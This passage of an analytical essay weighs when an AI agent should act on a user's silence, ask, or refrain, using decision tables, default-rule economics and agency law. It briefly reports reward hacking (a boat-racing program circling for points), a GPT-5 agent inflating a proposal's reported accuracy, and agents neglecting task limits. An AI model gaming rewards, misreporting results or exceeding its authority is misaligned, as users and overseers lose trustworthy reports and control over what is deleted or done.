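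The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that the exceptions are too common for this to be the default. People stay silent because they ration their objections so that others will keep listening, because they fear someone with power over them, or because they are tired and distracted. In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), she adds that the other person often can't tell which of these reasons applies. In the formula, f is therefore often low and hard to estimate. Klieber goes further, arguing that some silences convey dissent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions apply. In such cases, an objector may be more likely than an approver to say nothing.

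Goldberg replies in *Silence Misinterpreted* that the default helps to explain what is wrong with silencing people under oppression. Someone who cannot safely object is wronged further if everyone else acts as though they had agreed. This explains well why silencing does harm, but a widespread habit of misreading silence would explain it equally well. The reply therefore doesn't show that the default reading is usually correct, which an agent needs to know before it deletes anything.

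"Silence is consent" is a shortened proverb. Manatt's *How Golden Is Silence?* quotes the longer Latin version, under which a silent person is taken to agree if they ought to have spoken and were able to. Both conditions make an objector more likely to speak up, so the longer version fits the formula much better.

### Act, ask or refrain

A 4% chance of objection may be low enough for one action and far too high for another, so the agent also has to consider the stakes. Suppose that deleting the server branches is worth 5 if the user approves and -10 if they object, while leaving the server alone is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1 for the time and annoyance. Suppose also that the user answers truthfully, so an agent that asks will delete the branches only if the user approves.

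If q is the chance that a silent principal would object, acting is worth 5(1 − q) − 10q on average, and asking is worth 5(1 − q) − 1. The following results cover the three examples and a fourth with a larger loss.

| Who would have spoken up | Loss if the user objects | Chance of objection | Act | Ask | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of objectors, no approvers | 10 | 4% | **4.4** | 3.8 | 0 |
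| 10% of objectors, no approvers | 10 | 28% | 0.8 | **2.6** | 0 |
| 10% of objectors, 60% of approvers | 10 | 49% | −2.4 | **1.5** | 0 |
| 90% of objectors, no approvers | 100 | 4% | 0.7 | **3.8** | 0 |

The agent should act in the first case and ask in the others. It gets the benefit of an approved deletion whether it acts at once or asks first, so that benefit doesn't affect the choice between the two. Acting is better when the expected loss, 10q, is smaller than the cost of asking, which here means q is below 10%. With a loss of 100, the limit is 1%. Silence is equally strong evidence in the first and last rows, but in the last row it doesn't justify acting without asking.

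With these numbers, refraining is best only when the chance of objection is above 80%, because the user is then too likely to refuse for the question to be worth the interruption. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should act when q is below one third and refrain when it is higher. It would then act in the second case as well, though only for a small expected gain. An agent working overnight can usually do better by leaving the branches until morning, when it can ask, unless the delay would do significant harm. If the cost of asking is above about 3.3, asking is not the best choice at any value of q.

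In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose that people make a similar comparison. They define expected regret as the amount someone can expect to lose by choosing now instead of with full information. In one experiment, participants imagined a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one the friend meant, or do something else. In other scenarios, the possible mistakes were worse, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

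Across the scenarios, a little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. People were also more likely to ask when mistakes would be more serious, though this effect was much smaller. That may be because asking a friend takes so little effort that people already found it worthwhile when only a kitchen cabinet was at stake.

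People may also look for an answer that makes a clarifying question unnecessary. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a customer asked a bartender "What drinks do you have?" without making clear what sort they wanted. Participants playing the bartender tended to list all the drinks when there were few, and were more likely to ask about the customer's preference when there were many. Similarly, a coding agent can list the branches before it deletes any.

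In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the comparison into AI agents. Before asking a question, the agent imagines the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and averages those gains. It asks only if the average exceeds a fixed penalty per question. Unlike the branch calculation, this method allows for questions that settle only part of the uncertainty. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions.

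One of those alternatives was to keep asking until the agent's confidence passed a chosen threshold. The weakness of a single threshold is that 96% confidence is enough in the first row of the table but not in the last. But the method of Dong and colleagues still relies on the language model's own list of what the user might want. If that list leaves out the possibility that the server matters, the agent will see no value in asking about it.

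### Reversible mistakes and repeated questions

A mistake does less harm if somebody can undo it. Suppose a colleague notices a wrongly deleted branch in time in nine cases out of ten, and restoring it then reduces the loss from 10 to 2. The average loss from an unwanted deletion is 2.8. In the second example, where the chance of objection is 28%, the expected loss falls to about 0.8, which is less than the cost of asking, so the agent should now act without asking.

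But if colleagues notice only half the time, the average loss is 6, the expected loss is about 1.7, and the agent should ask. So whether anyone will notice in time matters more than whether recovery is technically possible. An agent can make recovery more likely by keeping backup copies and telling the user and the affected colleagues what it has deleted. Reading a report may take some attention, but work can continue without a reply.

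The burden of asking also grows with the number of questions. Forty separate questions about forty branches would add 40 to that burden at the earlier rate, while one message with a list might add only 2 or 3. The agent can often group branches that raise the same doubt, such as all those a colleague changed last week.

Users may also answer less carefully when an agent asks often. Suppose the user reads only 30% of the agent's requests and approves the rest unread. A question then prevents 30% of the unwanted deletions, so asking is better than acting only if 30% of the expected loss exceeds the cost of the question. In the second example, the question reduces the expected loss by about 0.8 and costs 1, so the agent does slightly better by acting. In the third, asking is worth −1.9 and acting −2.4, so the agent should leave the server alone. A user's inattention can therefore be a reason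 for more caution or less, depending on how likely the user is to object.

Anthropic has observed that people stop looking closely at what they approve, so a needless question about a harmless action may also use up attention that the user will need for a dangerous one. An agent that weighs the drawbacks of each question separately will miss this effect and ask too often.

### Two conventions that sustain themselves

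The calculation so far treats f and g as fixed, but users decide what to type partly by guessing what the agent will do if they type nothing.

As with the symmetry problem, the meaning of silence depends on the default both sides know. Under a permissive convention, principals who object speak up, and those who approve don't need to. The probability of silence is then close to 1 if the principal approves (f) and close to 0 if the principal objects (g), so the agent is right to act on silence.

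Under a restrictive convention, approvers speak up instead. Then f is close to 0 and g is close to 1, and the agent is right to treat silence as an objection. Each convention sustains itself because neither users nor agents gain by departing from it alone. A developer who finds that silent users rarely object has not shown that the permissive convention was better, because under the restrictive convention the same developer would have found that silent users rarely wanted the server touched.

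The conventions do differ in who has to speak. *Silence* (2018), a paper on networks of computers, points out that silence can be informative only if a message would have arrived under other circumstances, and that relying on silence can shift the burden of communication from some situations to others. Among the thousand users, the permissive convention requires messages from the 300 who object, and the restrictive one from the 700 who approve. Which convention is less burdensome overall also depends on the mistakes each produces, a comparison that economists make when they study default rules.

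A crashed computer also sends no message, so the others can infer less from a computer's silence. The same is true of users who overlook the server. With a loss of 10 and a cost of asking of 1, an agent should keep acting on silence only if at least 74% of objectors speak up. Under the restrictive convention, it should refrain without asking only if at least 89% of approvers speak up. Below the relevant threshold, the agent should ask.

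One such convention is Horn's rule, under which people leave the expected meaning unstated and speak only when they mean something surprising. In *The evolution of Horn's rule*, De Jaegher (2008) argues that standard game theory cannot explain why this convention wins out over its opposite, but that an evolutionary model can. The model begins with nobody sending a signal, so listeners already assume the likelier meaning. A signal for the unlikely meaning can then catch on.

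The branch example can develop in the same way if the agent can't ask. At first nobody mentions the server, so the agent knows only that there is a 30% chance the user would object. Acting is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent deletes the branches, and users who object learn to say so. De Jaegher identifies an exception to Horn's rule, and high stakes produce one here. If the loss is 100, acting is worth −26.5 on average, so the agent leaves the server alone and users who approve learn to speak up, even though they are the majority.

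A convention can sustain itself even when a better one exists. *Game theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests* notes that some signalling games have both efficient and inefficient equilibria in which signals distinguish one situation from another. Users and agents can therefore get stuck with a convention that requires unnecessary typing.

Lawyers handling company sales have recently put less in contracts because they were surer how others would read their silence. In these sales, "sandbagging" means that the buyer knows one of the seller's assurances is false, completes the purchase anyway and then claims compensation. Contracts can allow or forbid this, and a default rule applies if they don't mention it. In *The Sound of Silence*, Choi, Gulati and Ball (2026) examined 3,642 public agreements from 2010 to 2025 and interviewed practitioners. They argue that judges strengthened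 the default by informally reassuring leading lawyers, despite a Delaware court decision that might have been expected to make it less certain. Negotiating an express clause takes time and can annoy clients, so lawyers left the matter out.

Those lawyers could learn the convention from judges at conferences and committee meetings. People who use AI agents may have learned different conventions from different programs. Suppose half of the thousand users are used to the permissive convention and half to the restrictive one. Half the objectors and half the approvers then speak up, leaving 150 silent objectors and 350 silent approvers. The chance that a silent user objects is still 30%, the same as for all thousand users. Asking is now worth 2.5 and acting only 0.5, so the agent should ask, unless it has already told its users how it will interpret their silence.

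## Choosing a default rule: the economics of incomplete contracts

When some users expect an agent to treat silence as permission and others expect the opposite, somebody has to pick one rule and tell everyone. Legislatures and courts do this for contracts, and economists have studied which rule they should pick. The best rule depends partly on why the parties left the contract incomplete.

### Why people leave gaps

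Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. They may not have thought of hurricanes, or may have decided that a clause about them wasn't worth drafting.

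Parties to a contract may also leave out a term because a court would struggle to check it. The legal scholar Rebecca Stone explains in *Democratic Defaults* (2026) that parties can sensibly agree to go ahead even in an unlikely event where cancelling would be better, if proving that the event had happened would be very expensive. The instruction "Delete the branches nobody cares about" is similarly hard to check, because Git doesn't record whether anyone cares about a branch.

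Some gaps in contracts are useful. In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon asked why firms hire employees and choose their tasks later, when they could buy a specified piece of work. He argued that an employer who doesn't yet know which task will matter gains by waiting, and a worker will agree to this for a wage if they don't much mind which task it turns out to be. Suppose a firm will need someone either to sort the mail or to staff the front desk, with equal chances. The task it needs is worth 10 to the firm and the other is worth 4. A contract for sorting mail is then worth 7 on average. Choosing on the day is worth 10, minus the worker's average loss from being sent to the desk half the time. If a day at the desk is 2 worse for the worker than a day with the mail, the average loss is 1, and firm and worker together get 9. If it is 8 worse, the average loss is 4 and they get only 6, less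 than under the mail contract, because the firm will still send the worker to the desk whenever it needs someone there.

In Simon's model, the principal fills the gap by giving an order later, but a user who types one sentence and steps away leaves the agent to fill it. Simon's argument is therefore a better case for an agent that waits for further orders than for one that decides for itself.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi (2002) modelled the cost of writing a contract phrase by phrase. They distinguished rigid terms, which apply whatever happens, from discretion, where the contract doesn't specify what to do. Suppose each phrase costs a user 0.5. "Leave the server alone" is one phrase. "Leave the server alone, unless a branch is merged and a year old" is three, and costs 1.5. If the user loses 5 whenever the short version wrongly protects the server, the short version is better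 as long as this happens less than 20% of the time. Saying nothing is better still if the user would lose less than 0.5 on average by relying on the agent's judgement.

A principal may say little to a good agent because they trust it, and an overly cautious agent would waste that trust. A rigid instruction creates the opposite problem, because it has no visible gap but may cover a case the principal never considered and would have wanted to exempt.

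### What each default costs

Suppose again that 30% of users would object to deletions on the server. An unwanted deletion is a loss of 10, failing to make a wanted deletion is a loss of 5, and speaking up is a loss of 0.5. Objectors have to speak up under the permissive default, and approvers have to under the restrictive default. In either case, 80% of those who need to speak up do so.

Let p be the chance that the user objects, s the chance that someone who needs to speak does so, and c the cost of speaking. Let L be the loss from an unwanted act and M the loss from a wanted act left undone. The expected costs per user are:

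Permissive default = p × [sc + (1 − s)L]

Restrictive default = (1 − p) × [sc + (1 − s)M]

| Default | Who has to speak | Cost of speaking | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | The 30% who object | 0.12 | 0.60 | **0.72** |
| Restrictive | The 70% who approve | 0.28 | 0.70 | **0.98** |

The permissive default performs better here, mainly because fewer people have to state their wishes. The ranking reverses once the loss from an unwanted deletion exceeds about 14.3. That loss should include what colleagues lose, so a developer who counts only the user's own losses will choose the permissive default too often.

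The result also depends on objectors and approvers being equally likely to speak up. People who want the server cleaned have usually thought about the server, while many who would object have not. If approvers still speak up 80% of the time, the restrictive default costs less when fewer than about 71% of objectors speak up. If only 40% of objectors do, the permissive default costs 1.86, almost twice as much as the restrictive one.

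The comparison changes again if the agent can ask questions. Suppose it follows the restrictive default but asks every silent user about the server, at a cost of 1 per question. It would ask 44% of users, and the total cost would fall from 0.98 to 0.72, the same as under the permissive default. This total doesn't rise with the damage from an unwanted deletion, because the agent never deletes anything on the server without an answer. If users read the questions, the restrictive default with questions therefore has the lower total cost whenever an unwanted deletion costs more than 10.

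### Majoritarian defaults

A majoritarian default is the rule that most people in the parties' position would want. In the economic account Stone summarises, it helps parties who would never have thought about the gap and saves drafting for those who would have filled it the same way. For example, if a contract for the sale of goods leaves the price open, the American commercial code supplies "a reasonable price at the time for delivery".

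The default most people want does not always cost the least. In the branch example, 70% of users approve of the deletions, so the permissive default is majoritarian even when an unwanted deletion costs 100. At that level, the permissive default costs 6.12 per user, while the restrictive default still costs 0.98.

Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *Default Rule Project*, are pessimistic about attempts to write such rules for commercial parties in general. Those parties differ a great deal, so a lawmaker seeking the best compromise would need to know how their wishes vary and how much it costs them to contract around a rule they dislike. The common law has a few defaults that work in many trades, such as measuring a buyer's loss by the difference between the market and contract prices. Schwartz and Scott argue that legislators who tried to add more mostly produced vague standards that businesses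 contract out of.

A software developer is better placed, because they can ask a sample of users what they wanted and set different defaults for beginners and experts. But when a default varies from user to user, it is harder for each of them to know, so the developer can infer less from their silence.

### Hadley v. Baxendale and penalty defaults

Law students still read an English case from 1854 on this subject. The crankshaft of a steam engine broke at a mill in Gloucester, and the owners gave it to a carrier to take to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late. The mill had no spare shaft and stood idle, so the owners sued for their lost profits. The court held that a carrier is liable for losses that follow naturally from a delay, or that both sides could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. The owners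 could not recover their profits because the court thought most millers who send off a broken shaft would not have to stop work, and it assumed the owners had not told the carrier that their mill had to.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic case for this rule. Of 100 customers, 80 would lose 10 if their parcel were late and 20 would lose 200. A carrier using ordinary care delivers late 10% of the time. Extra care costs 5 per parcel and reduces this to 2%. Ordinary care is best for the 80, whose expected loss is only 1. Extra care is best for the other 20, because it costs 5 and leaves an expected loss of 4, for a total of 9, compared with 20 under ordinary care. The carrier can't tell the two groups apart unless customers tell it, and competition keeps its prices equal to its costs.

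If the carrier is liable for every loss, it adds 4.8 to everyone's price to cover the average claim. The 20 customers with the most at stake have no reason to speak, because they get cover worth 20 for 4.8. The other 80 overpay by 3.8 and will ask for limited liability if asking costs less than that. If it costs more, everyone stays silent and the 20 valuable parcels travel with ordinary care.

Under the rule in Hadley, the carrier is liable only for the ordinary loss of 10 and adds 1 to the price. The 80 can stay silent. A customer with 200 at stake would bear nearly all of it and will speak up to get extra care. The total costs for the 100 parcels, including the cost of speaking, are:

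| Default | If speaking costs 0.5 | If speaking costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier liable for all losses | 300 | 480 |
| Carrier liable for ordinary losses only | **270** | **340** |

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) called a rule of this kind a penalty default. It sets a term that the better-informed party does not want, which gives that party a reason to speak and reveal useful information. They argued that lawmakers should sometimes prefer such a rule to a majoritarian one, because people leave gaps strategically as well as to save effort. A customer shipping a valuable parcel might keep quiet about its value to get a low price, and a court that always supplied the term the parties would have wanted would reward this.

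*Hadley* is the standard example of a default designed to "induce separation" (*Questionable Ascent*, 1999), that is, to get different kinds of customers to reveal which kind they are. This can fail if only one carrier serves the route, because the carrier may respond to news of a valuable parcel by raising its price. In the example, speaking at a cost of 0.5 saves the customer 10.5, so a price rise above 10.5 would keep them silent. Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, notes that customers with different stakes can remain indistinguishable even where the better-informed party has the market power, though he agrees "emphatically" that penalty defaults can work well in some circumstances, perhaps many.

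### Who knows what

In *Hadley* the customer had the useful information, but with an AI agent, the user, the agent and its developer each have some of it. The user may know that a branch on the server holds the only copy of a colleague's work. The agent has information about which branches its command will delete, and the developer knows how the agent treats silence.

Another of Ayres and Gertner's examples fits this better. A buyer puts down a deposit on a house and then backs out, and the seller's contract with the estate agent doesn't settle who keeps the money. Most people might choose to split it. Ayres and Gertner preferred to give it all to the seller, because the estate agent handles such contracts every week and is far more likely to know the rule. An estate agent who wants a share will then raise the subject, and the seller will learn that there is something to negotiate. A restrictive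 default works the same way on a coding agent built to finish its tasks. The agent has to mention the server before cleaning it up, so a user who had forgotten about it finds out in time.

The permissive default puts the pressure to provide information on users instead. This works on users who know about the server and how the agent treats silence, but those who know neither just suffer the penalty. A penalty default is therefore a poor way to get information from beginners.

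Default rules that penalize a party for withholding information cannot produce information that nobody has. *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults* compares these rules with delegation, in which the parties name events that entitle a chosen third party to supplement the contract. Delegation suits events that neither side has special knowledge of in advance. For example, a user could write "if anything odd turns up, ask Priya", which takes less foresight than listing the odd things.

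Every default also needs a rule about what counts as opting out of it. *Regulating Opt Out* (Ayres 2012) calls these altering rules and argues that lawmakers should weigh the burden of opting out against the harm from various errors. If "clean up everything" is enough to include the server, opting out is easy, but some users will do it by accident. GitHub makes people type a repository's name before deleting it, which is tedious but hard to do by mistake. An agent could reasonably accept loose wording for deletions that are easy to undo and require exact wording for irreversible ones.

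### Are there any penalty defaults in contract law?

In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, Posner (2006) denied that such rules exist. Ayres (2006) replied in *Ya-Huh* that they do exist and should. The economist Eric Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, left the legal question to lawyers and asked whether the rules have a theoretical justification. Ayres took him to be arguing that they are inefficient.

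The *Hadley* example shows why people can disagree about whether a given rule is a penalty default. Limited liability pressures the 20 customers with valuable parcels to speak up, but the other 80 want it, so it is equally a majoritarian default. We can't tell which description is right by observing that courts apply the rule, or even that it makes people speak.

Contracts that leave out the quantity are a better candidate. American courts usually refuse to enforce a sale of goods that doesn't state one, though hardly anyone signs a contract intending to trade nothing. The parties can easily write down a number, while a court would find it hard to guess later. Even here, Stone denies that the rule is meant to penalise anyone. She thinks a court should decline to enforce the contract because it has no neutral way to choose a quantity, and that this leaves the parties free to settle it themselves.

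Even if Posner is right about judges, that doesn't affect the design of agents. A developer can adopt a rule because it gets the right people to speak up, regardless of what courts were doing in 1854, and can then check whether they do.

### Estimating or eliciting what a legislature wants

Courts face the same choice when a statute is unclear. In *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2002) argues that judges should normally minimise the expected dissatisfaction of "enactable preferences", meaning those the legislature could turn into law. This rule can favour a moderate reading even when the legislature more likely wanted a more extreme one.

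Suppose a court can read a statute narrowly, moderately or broadly, and estimates the chances that the legislature wants each reading at 40%, 20% and 40%. The legislature's dissatisfaction is 5 if the court's reading is one step away from the one it wants and 10 if it is two steps away. Expected dissatisfaction is 5 for the narrow and broad readings and 4 for the moderate one, although the moderate reading is the least likely to be right. Similarly, an agent unsure whether to delete a branch or leave it might archive it, provided nobody's work depends on the branch staying where it is.

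Many traditional rules for reading statutes don't fit this account, because they run against what the legislature probably wanted. One is the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Elhauge's companion article, *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002), explains such rules as attempts to provoke the legislature into making its wishes clear. A legislature is likely to change the law if it finds a reading too lenient, because prosecutors and voters will complain. It is less likely to correct a reading it finds too harsh, because few influential people will complain on behalf of convicted criminals.

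Eliciting is better than estimating when a court is unsure what the legislature wants, when the legislature is much more likely to correct one mistake than the other, and when the wrong rule does little harm in the meantime. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the legislature wants the harsh reading. It would correct a wrongly lenient reading 90% of the time, but a wrongly harsh one only 10% of the time. If the court chooses the harsh reading, the law ends up as the legislature wants in 64% of cases. If the court chooses the lenient reading, this happens in 94% of cases, although in most of those cases the law is wrong until the legislature corrects it. Elhauge (2007) adds that lawyers' rules of interpretation often seem to contradict each other because some suit cases for estimating and others suit cases for eliciting.

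These conditions hold more often for an AI agent than for a court. A user may reply in seconds, while a legislature may take years. Users also complain sooner about branches left on the server than about missing ones. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same argument for restrictive defaults in computer security. But eliciting the user's preference fails when the user is away until morning and the job can't wait, so the agent has to estimate it.

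### Consent and justice

The arguments so far judge a default by its consequences. Randy Barnett, a legal scholar who bases contract on consent, argued in 1992 that silence can be genuine consent to a default. People who agree to be legally bound rely on a shared, common-sense understanding of what such agreements include, and when a default matches that understanding, their silence accepts it. When one party knows the legal rules and the other has no good reason to learn them, the default should match what the uninformed party would expect, so that anyone who wants something different has to say so.

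This comes close to a penalty default, though Barnett favors it because it makes consent more real. For AI agents, it suggests that the default should follow what an ordinary user would expect from "clean up old branches" rather than what the developer wrote on a settings page. If ordinary users have no expectation about the server, they aren't accepting anything about it by staying silent.

Stone doubts that consent alone can justify default rules. Parties who have never heard of a default have not agreed to it. Those who know the rule but find it too much trouble to change have agreed only in the sense that they wanted to avoid the trouble. If their preference for saving effort justifies the default, the justification rests on what is good for them, not on consent alone.

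Stone also rejects the hypothetical bargain, the idea that courts should supply the terms the parties would have agreed to when they signed. She regards a contract as a joint, good-faith attempt to work out what justice between the parties requires. The agreement is provisional because their understanding may improve, and a court filling a gap should help them settle what justice requires now. She still favours majoritarian defaults, because a typical term gives the parties a neutral starting point without judging what is special about their relationship.

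Two cases show how this works. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an employer had promised an architect a "fair share" of his profits. The New York court refused to put a figure on the share. Stone agrees, because the architect might not have accepted the work without it and nothing showed what the parties meant by "fair". In *Oglebay Norton v. Armco* (1990), the pricing formula in a long-term shipping contract had stopped working. The Ohio court set prices for past seasons within the range proved and ordered the parties to negotiate prices for later seasons. Stone thinks the parties were committed to continuing the relationship on any reasonable terms because both had invested heavily in it.

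This is a reason for an agent to ask the user what they want now rather than reconstruct what they would have said an hour ago, since the user may have learned something in between. Stone's account also requires that an agreement respect the rights of people outside it, so a user's consent would not settle what happens to a colleague's branch. The rest of the account applies less easily to agents, because a user and a program are not two people working out what they owe each other.

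*Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) offers a further justification for defaults, that they give people the freedom to "write and rewrite the story of our lives". For an agent, this would favour actions the user can later reverse, even where most users would never want to reverse them.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Developers train some AI systems to score highly on a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to go in circles hitting targets for points without finishing the race. Designers leave such gaps for many of the reasons that people leave them in contracts. They can't foresee everything, more detail takes more work, and they don't know how to express some of what they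 want in a form that a program can learn from.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" uses as its main example a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either, because law and custom add a term to it. They know the employer might make them pay for the vase or dismiss them, and they would be ashamed of having broken it.

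Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not reproduce this term. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, most people would want the robot to break the vase. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may not want it broken. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers cannot write down all of a community's norms, just as they cannot write a complete contract. An AI system should instead learn to predict which actions the community would condemn, and count those actions as losses.

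Predicting how the team would react differs from inferring what the user would have instructed. A user may not care about a colleague's branch and would say so if asked, but the team may still have a rule against deleting other people's work. In that case, only predicting the team's reaction protects the colleague.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, strong rewards for that one pull effort away from the other. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative teaching. Training an AI agent mainly on whether it finishes the job could similarly weaken its restraint, which is harder to measure. The gap that Huang and colleagues found between finishing a task and respecting its limits is consistent with that effect but doesn't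 prove it, because their tests did not vary how developers had trained the agents.

Contracts and commands have gaps for similar reasons, and in both cases the gaps have to be filled from outside the text. The analogy is weaker on enforcement because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise, external penalties are difficult to transfer to AI. A carrier takes more care if it has to pay for late parcels, but a coding agent pays nothing when it loses a branch. A penalty default can still influence the agent's developer, who may lose customers and can change how the agent works.

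The robot in the example also has only its reward to guide it. Agents built on language models were trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn, and can predict that a vase will break without a special term in the reward. They may still give such information too little weight. The GPT-5 agent that inflated a proposal's reported accuracy almost certainly had the information that people object to invented results.

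Sometimes there is no norm to learn. Developers' habits about old branches developed when people deleted a few at a time and recognised most of the names, so they give little guidance for a program that can delete hundreds in a second. When custom doesn't settle a question, people can go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI agents will need specialised institutions of their own.

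## How the law treats agents whose instructions run out

When a human agent misreads an incomplete instruction and somebody loses money, a court may have to decide who pays. Parsons stated the general position in *The Law of Contracts*, a nineteenth-century American treatise. An agent with clear instructions must follow them in every respect, while the duty of an agent with partial or no instructions depends on what the two parties intended and understood. Courts have since worked out when an agent may act on its own understanding and when it must ask.

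### Authority that nobody stated

According to the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants it to act. A wish the principal never showed doesn't create authority, and neither does a hunch unsupported by the principal's words or conduct. The test applies when the agent acts, so an agent that reasonably misreads the principal still has authority.

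Implied authority is the part of actual authority that the principal does not state. It covers acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, gives the example of a car owner who tells an agent to repair the brakes. The owner need not specify the half-inch socket or which way to turn it, but has plainly not authorised a laboratory to develop new braking technology. It is less clear whether the agent may order parts. That depends on what garages usually do, whether this owner has paid for parts before without complaint, and whether the brakes can work without new parts.

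Implied authority can bind people to terms they never considered. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, a case reported by the American Law Institute, homeowners had hired roofers to order and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the packaging, including a requirement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. In 2018 a federal appeals court held the homeowners to those terms, because people who hire a roofer to buy shingles also authorise the roofer to accept the conditions of sale. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" on a shopping site may put its user in much the same position.

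On other subjects the law treats silence as prohibition. An agent may not take a secret commission, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for its own ends, even if nobody mentioned these things. The principal can consent to them, but only after the agent has disclosed the material facts. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that this duty of loyalty saves principals from writing long instructions to close every gap an agent might exploit. The default in agency law therefore varies, generally allowing unstated steps that serve the task but not those the agent takes for its own benefit.

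### The duty to ask

Section 44 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), the predecessor of the current Restatement, covers ambiguous instructions. If an instruction is ambiguous because of facts the agent has no notice of, the agent may act on a reasonable belief about what the principal meant. Under comment c, however, an agent who should realise that conflicting readings are possible ordinarily has no authority to act and must contact the principal for more definite instructions.

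In *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978), the Supreme Court of Missouri made a brokerage firm bear the loss from an ambiguous order. While trading in Occidental Petroleum was suspended, David Leahy asked the firm's broker to buy 1,000 shares when the market opened. He meant the broker to wait until trading resumed, but the broker placed the order during the suspension. Leahy therefore got the price at which the exchange matched all the waiting orders, $18.25 a share. By the time the firm telephoned him, the stock was at $16, and he refused to pay. The firm later sold the shares at $13.25 and sued him for the loss, roughly $5,000. The court held that the broker should have seen both readings of the order and asked Leahy which one he meant.

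*Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1970) is closer to pure silence. William Gardenhire had sold some land in instalments. He wrote to the company handling the money, telling it to pay his share of each $200 monthly payment to his former wife to support their children. He could stop these payments with sixty days' notice. The buyers then paid off the remaining $9,749.31 at once, as their contract allowed. Gardenhire's letter didn't mention a lump sum, but the company sent his share to her. The court held that the company should have called him. There was good reason to doubt he would have agreed, since a lump sum took away his power to stop paying her. A year later he found that the children were in foster care and tried to stop the payments, but the money was gone.

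The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) appears to take the opposite view, stating that the principal bears the loss if an agent adopts a reasonable interpretation that the principal did not intend. The decisions are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the agent should have noticed the ambiguity. The principal chose the words and is better placed to prevent an ambiguity that the agent can't see. An agent who can see the ambiguity can usually resolve it by calling the principal.

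Taken literally, comment c would require agents to ask for clarification constantly, because a determined reader can find a second meaning in almost any instruction. The word "ordinarily" leaves courts some room, and under the current Restatement an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and seek clarification only in some circumstances. In Leahy's case, a one-minute call could have prevented a dispute over thousands of dollars.

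The comment covers what an agent *should* realise, so failing to notice a gap is no excuse. It would not protect the models in *AgentAbstain* that never raised the ambiguity in "finalize". An AI agent that does notice a gap may leave a written record of its reasoning, which would make its doubt easier to prove than a stockbroker's unrecorded doubt.

### When nobody answers

Section 47 of the older Restatement applies when something unforeseen happens, the agent's instructions do not cover it, and contacting the principal is impracticable. The agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

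English courts have applied similar conditions strictly. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), storms and then a strike delayed a cargo of tomatoes from Jersey to London. The tomatoes were going bad, so the railway sold them at the port, but it had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first. In *Prager v. Blatspiel* (1924), a London firm was holding furs for a dealer in Bucharest when the German occupation of Romania cut off contact. The firm sold the furs and lost in court because it could have kept them in cold storage until the war ended.

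Old branches can be left until the user is available, as the furs could. A folder that a program is about to wipe is urgent, as the tomatoes were. If the user entrusted the folder to the agent and can't be reached, section 47 would support stopping the program, but not deleting it.

### A buyer with a spending limit

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who has to send a document overnight. The principal allows up to $100 and wants delivery by 10 a.m. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, the agent probably has authority to choose UPS. But if the agent spends $150 and a court finds that it exceeded its authority, the agent owes the principal the extra $50.

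Suppose the only service that can deliver by ten costs $150, which is over the principal's spending limit. The principal never said whether the limit or the deadline mattered more. The agent can't infer permission to overspend from the deadline, because the principal expressly limited the price. It also can't assume that the principal would accept a late delivery for $75. Because the conflict is obvious, the agent has to ask the principal.

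If the principal doesn't answer, what the agent may do depends largely on what is in the envelope. A routine invoice can wait. But if the envelope contains a bid for a $200,000 contract and bidding closes at ten, waiting would cause a substantial loss, and the agent has a reasonable claim to emergency powers. The principal probably set the limit assuming that $100 would buy delivery by ten.

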